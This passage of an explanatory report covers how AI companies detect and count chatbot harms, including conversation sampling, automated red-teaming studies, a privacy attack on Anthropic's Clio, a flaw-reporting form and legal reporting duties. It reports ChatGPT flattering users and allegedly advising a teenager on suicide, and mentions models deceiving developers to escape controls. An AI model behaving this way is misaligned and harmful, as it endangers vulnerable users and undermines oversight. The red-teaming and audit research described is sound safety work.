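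In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that searched only complaints would therefore tend to miss them. The ratings are direct evidence that people can approve of answers that may harm them, as the flattering ChatGPT update had suggested.

The study measured the potential for harm because researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. It also examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, so it could miss dependence that builds up over many conversations.

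OpenAI has used AI judges to look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. It found that ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its behaviour in these conversations as in others. This method can find problems that users never reported, but it is poorly suited to the harms that Sharma and colleagues found, because those users were often pleased.

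In another OpenAI method, a new model writes the next answer in past conversations so that the company can estimate, before release, how often the model will misbehave. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, after identifying details had been removed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that these estimates were better than those based on conversations chosen for being difficult. OpenAI tracked only 20 kinds of known misbehaviour, although it also looked for new ones. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and these users may differ from those who refuse.

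### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of three problems:

| Sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

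ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people, as Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) pointed out. No incident database has close to that many entries. The estimates count users who showed these signs, not users whom ChatGPT harmed. Some people may be counted in more than one row.

Estimates of rare harms are sensitive to small detection errors. Suppose 1,500 users in a million show signs of suicidal intent. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 2,350 people. The estimate would be 0.23% when the true rate is 0.15%, even though the detector was almost always right. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly.

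Judging ChatGPT's answers was difficult too. The more than 170 clinicians who helped agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that a new version of the model gave 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models, five months after saying it had no such launch test.

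The estimates came two months after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. His parents alleged that ChatGPT had advised him on suicide and kept him from reaching out to family and friends (Arshad, 2025). A company has to choose which harms to count, and a lawsuit can influence that choice, though this one may not have been the reason for the count. With sampling, victims don't each have to complain, but someone still has to think of the harm or notice it among thousands of groups of conversations.

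### What sampling costs in privacy

Clio's usual privacy protections include removing groups with few conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops this rule and lets a few authorised staff link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic could hardly stop an abuser without identifying the account, but users have less privacy as a result.

Even Clio's protected summaries may reveal private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to expose invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations. The share fell when Clio analysed more conversations, and the study doesn't show that anyone has done this to real users.

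In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude's users through the tool. Each group designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages. The outside auditors Anthropic hired could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider that outside researchers, or people they know, might add conversations in order to identify users.

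The privacy rules also made the research harder, because nobody could read the original conversations to check whether a badly worded question had put them in misleading categories. Anthropic found the programme slow and expensive to run. The groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves, so the programme has not yet produced an independent count of harms. It also excluded business customers and companies that build products on Claude, as Anthropic explains in the appendix, so the sample would not have included a hiring tool that rejected people unfairly.

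Volunteers can provide evidence that chat records can't. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues for field tests, in which researchers observe ordinary people using an AI system in its real setting, but it does not report results from one. A company could follow volunteers for six months and ask about their sleep, friendships and use of the chatbot. This would suit chronic harm, but it would be slow, and people who are already isolated might be less likely to volunteer.

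### Automated red teaming

Automated red teaming doesn't require users' conversations, and it spares people some of the distress of writing attacks. It can also try far more prompts than a human team, but those prompts may cover only new versions of harms that people have already thought of.

Most methods start from something a person wrote. Anthropic explains that researchers first give Petri, its automated testing tool, instructions describing what they want to investigate. One model then holds long conversations with another, and a third model scores them. A later version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), added 70 scenarios. Other tools rewrite a set of starting prompts to fit different risk categories and styles of attack. *PersonaTeaming* notes that people usually choose those categories in advance.

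In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A model then used these to write 22,500 attacks on five other models. Instructions that named a harm either very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples was also associated with more successful attacks, while including definitions of harm was associated with fewer.

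A company could therefore get a different failure rate from the same model by rewriting a page of instructions. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions also limit which harms an exercise can find, so the people who write them shape the results even when a machine does the testing.

Training an attacker to succeed can narrow the search further. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker model only when its attacks worked, and measured how much its attacks on the same forbidden behaviour differed in meaning. After 24 rounds of training, the attacker kept about 62% of its original variety, while its first-attempt success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. A company that looked only at the success rate would see the improvement and miss the loss of variety.

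The experiment was small, with three runs and 26 forbidden behaviours, and variety initially increased in two of the runs. Tava didn't test an attacker that also earned rewards for variety. All the behaviours came from an existing list, so even a perfectly varied attacker would have found only new ways to produce harms already on the list.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attacks generally did better than people at challenges that required a systematic search, while people sometimes did better at challenges that required creativity. Ren and colleagues interviewed 15 red teamers in China, 11 of whom had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available.

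Automation therefore helps much more with finding new examples of known kinds of harm than with finding new kinds. It also favours harms that a model can judge from a transcript. Two automated teams that start from the same prompts will probably find many of the same flaws, so a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of flaws could be far too low.

### Making it easier to report a flaw

Some harms go unreported because the people who know about them don't know where to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, only three of which allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Many AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of their options, especially those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

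A flaw may affect several companies' models, but companies rarely seem to share reports with competitors. Someone who wants to warn every affected company may have to fill in a different form for each.

FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting any kind of AI flaw, including those outside the scope of bug bounties. It requires only six answers. The person reporting can download the completed report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. For child sexual abuse material, the form instead directs people to the authority they should contact, because even possessing the evidence is a crime in many places.

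The project follows a 2025 paper by Longpre and others that called for standard flaw reports and legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. A form can standardize the reports, but legal protection, which Longpre and colleagues still consider essential, depends on companies' policies or new laws.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Researchers have yet to study whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes. The form does not oblige a company to act on the reports it receives.

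The form is easy to use, but it will probably attract people who already know what a flaw report is. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, mostly from North American and European organisations. A Hausa speaker who receives bad advice about a product may not realise the advice is bad, and a shorter form won't help them recognise it.

More reports won't provide a reliable count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a collection of failures by AI agents, warns that its totals reflect who publishes. One independent research site supplied the largest block of records, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible. A company that encourages reports could therefore look more dangerous than one that ignores them.

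### Legal duties to report

Laws can require companies to disclose some information they would rather keep private. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble the California law, is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act also imposes a reporting duty on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them more detailed deadlines.

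| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
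| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

Under California law, harm is catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it happens in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon. Discrimination, misinformation, emotional dependence and a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot don't seem to fit any of the law's categories. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI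 to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

The EU's definition is much broader. It covers even a single death, as well as harm that an AI system causes indirectly, and the code mentions mental as well as physical health. Some discrimination could count as a breach of fundamental rights. But if a million people each became slightly lonelier, there would probably not be one reportable incident, and a company would have trouble proving that its chatbot had made any one of them lonelier.

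These duties begin only once a company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that something has happened. They can therefore correct a failure to disclose harms but not a failure to look for them. They might even discourage a company from looking, because a harm it never discovers creates no reporting deadline. A company with limited staff also has a reason to focus its monitoring on the incidents listed in the law, which would give severe and sudden harms still more attention.

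The public may learn little from individual reports. Companies in California send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but only the kinds the law defines.
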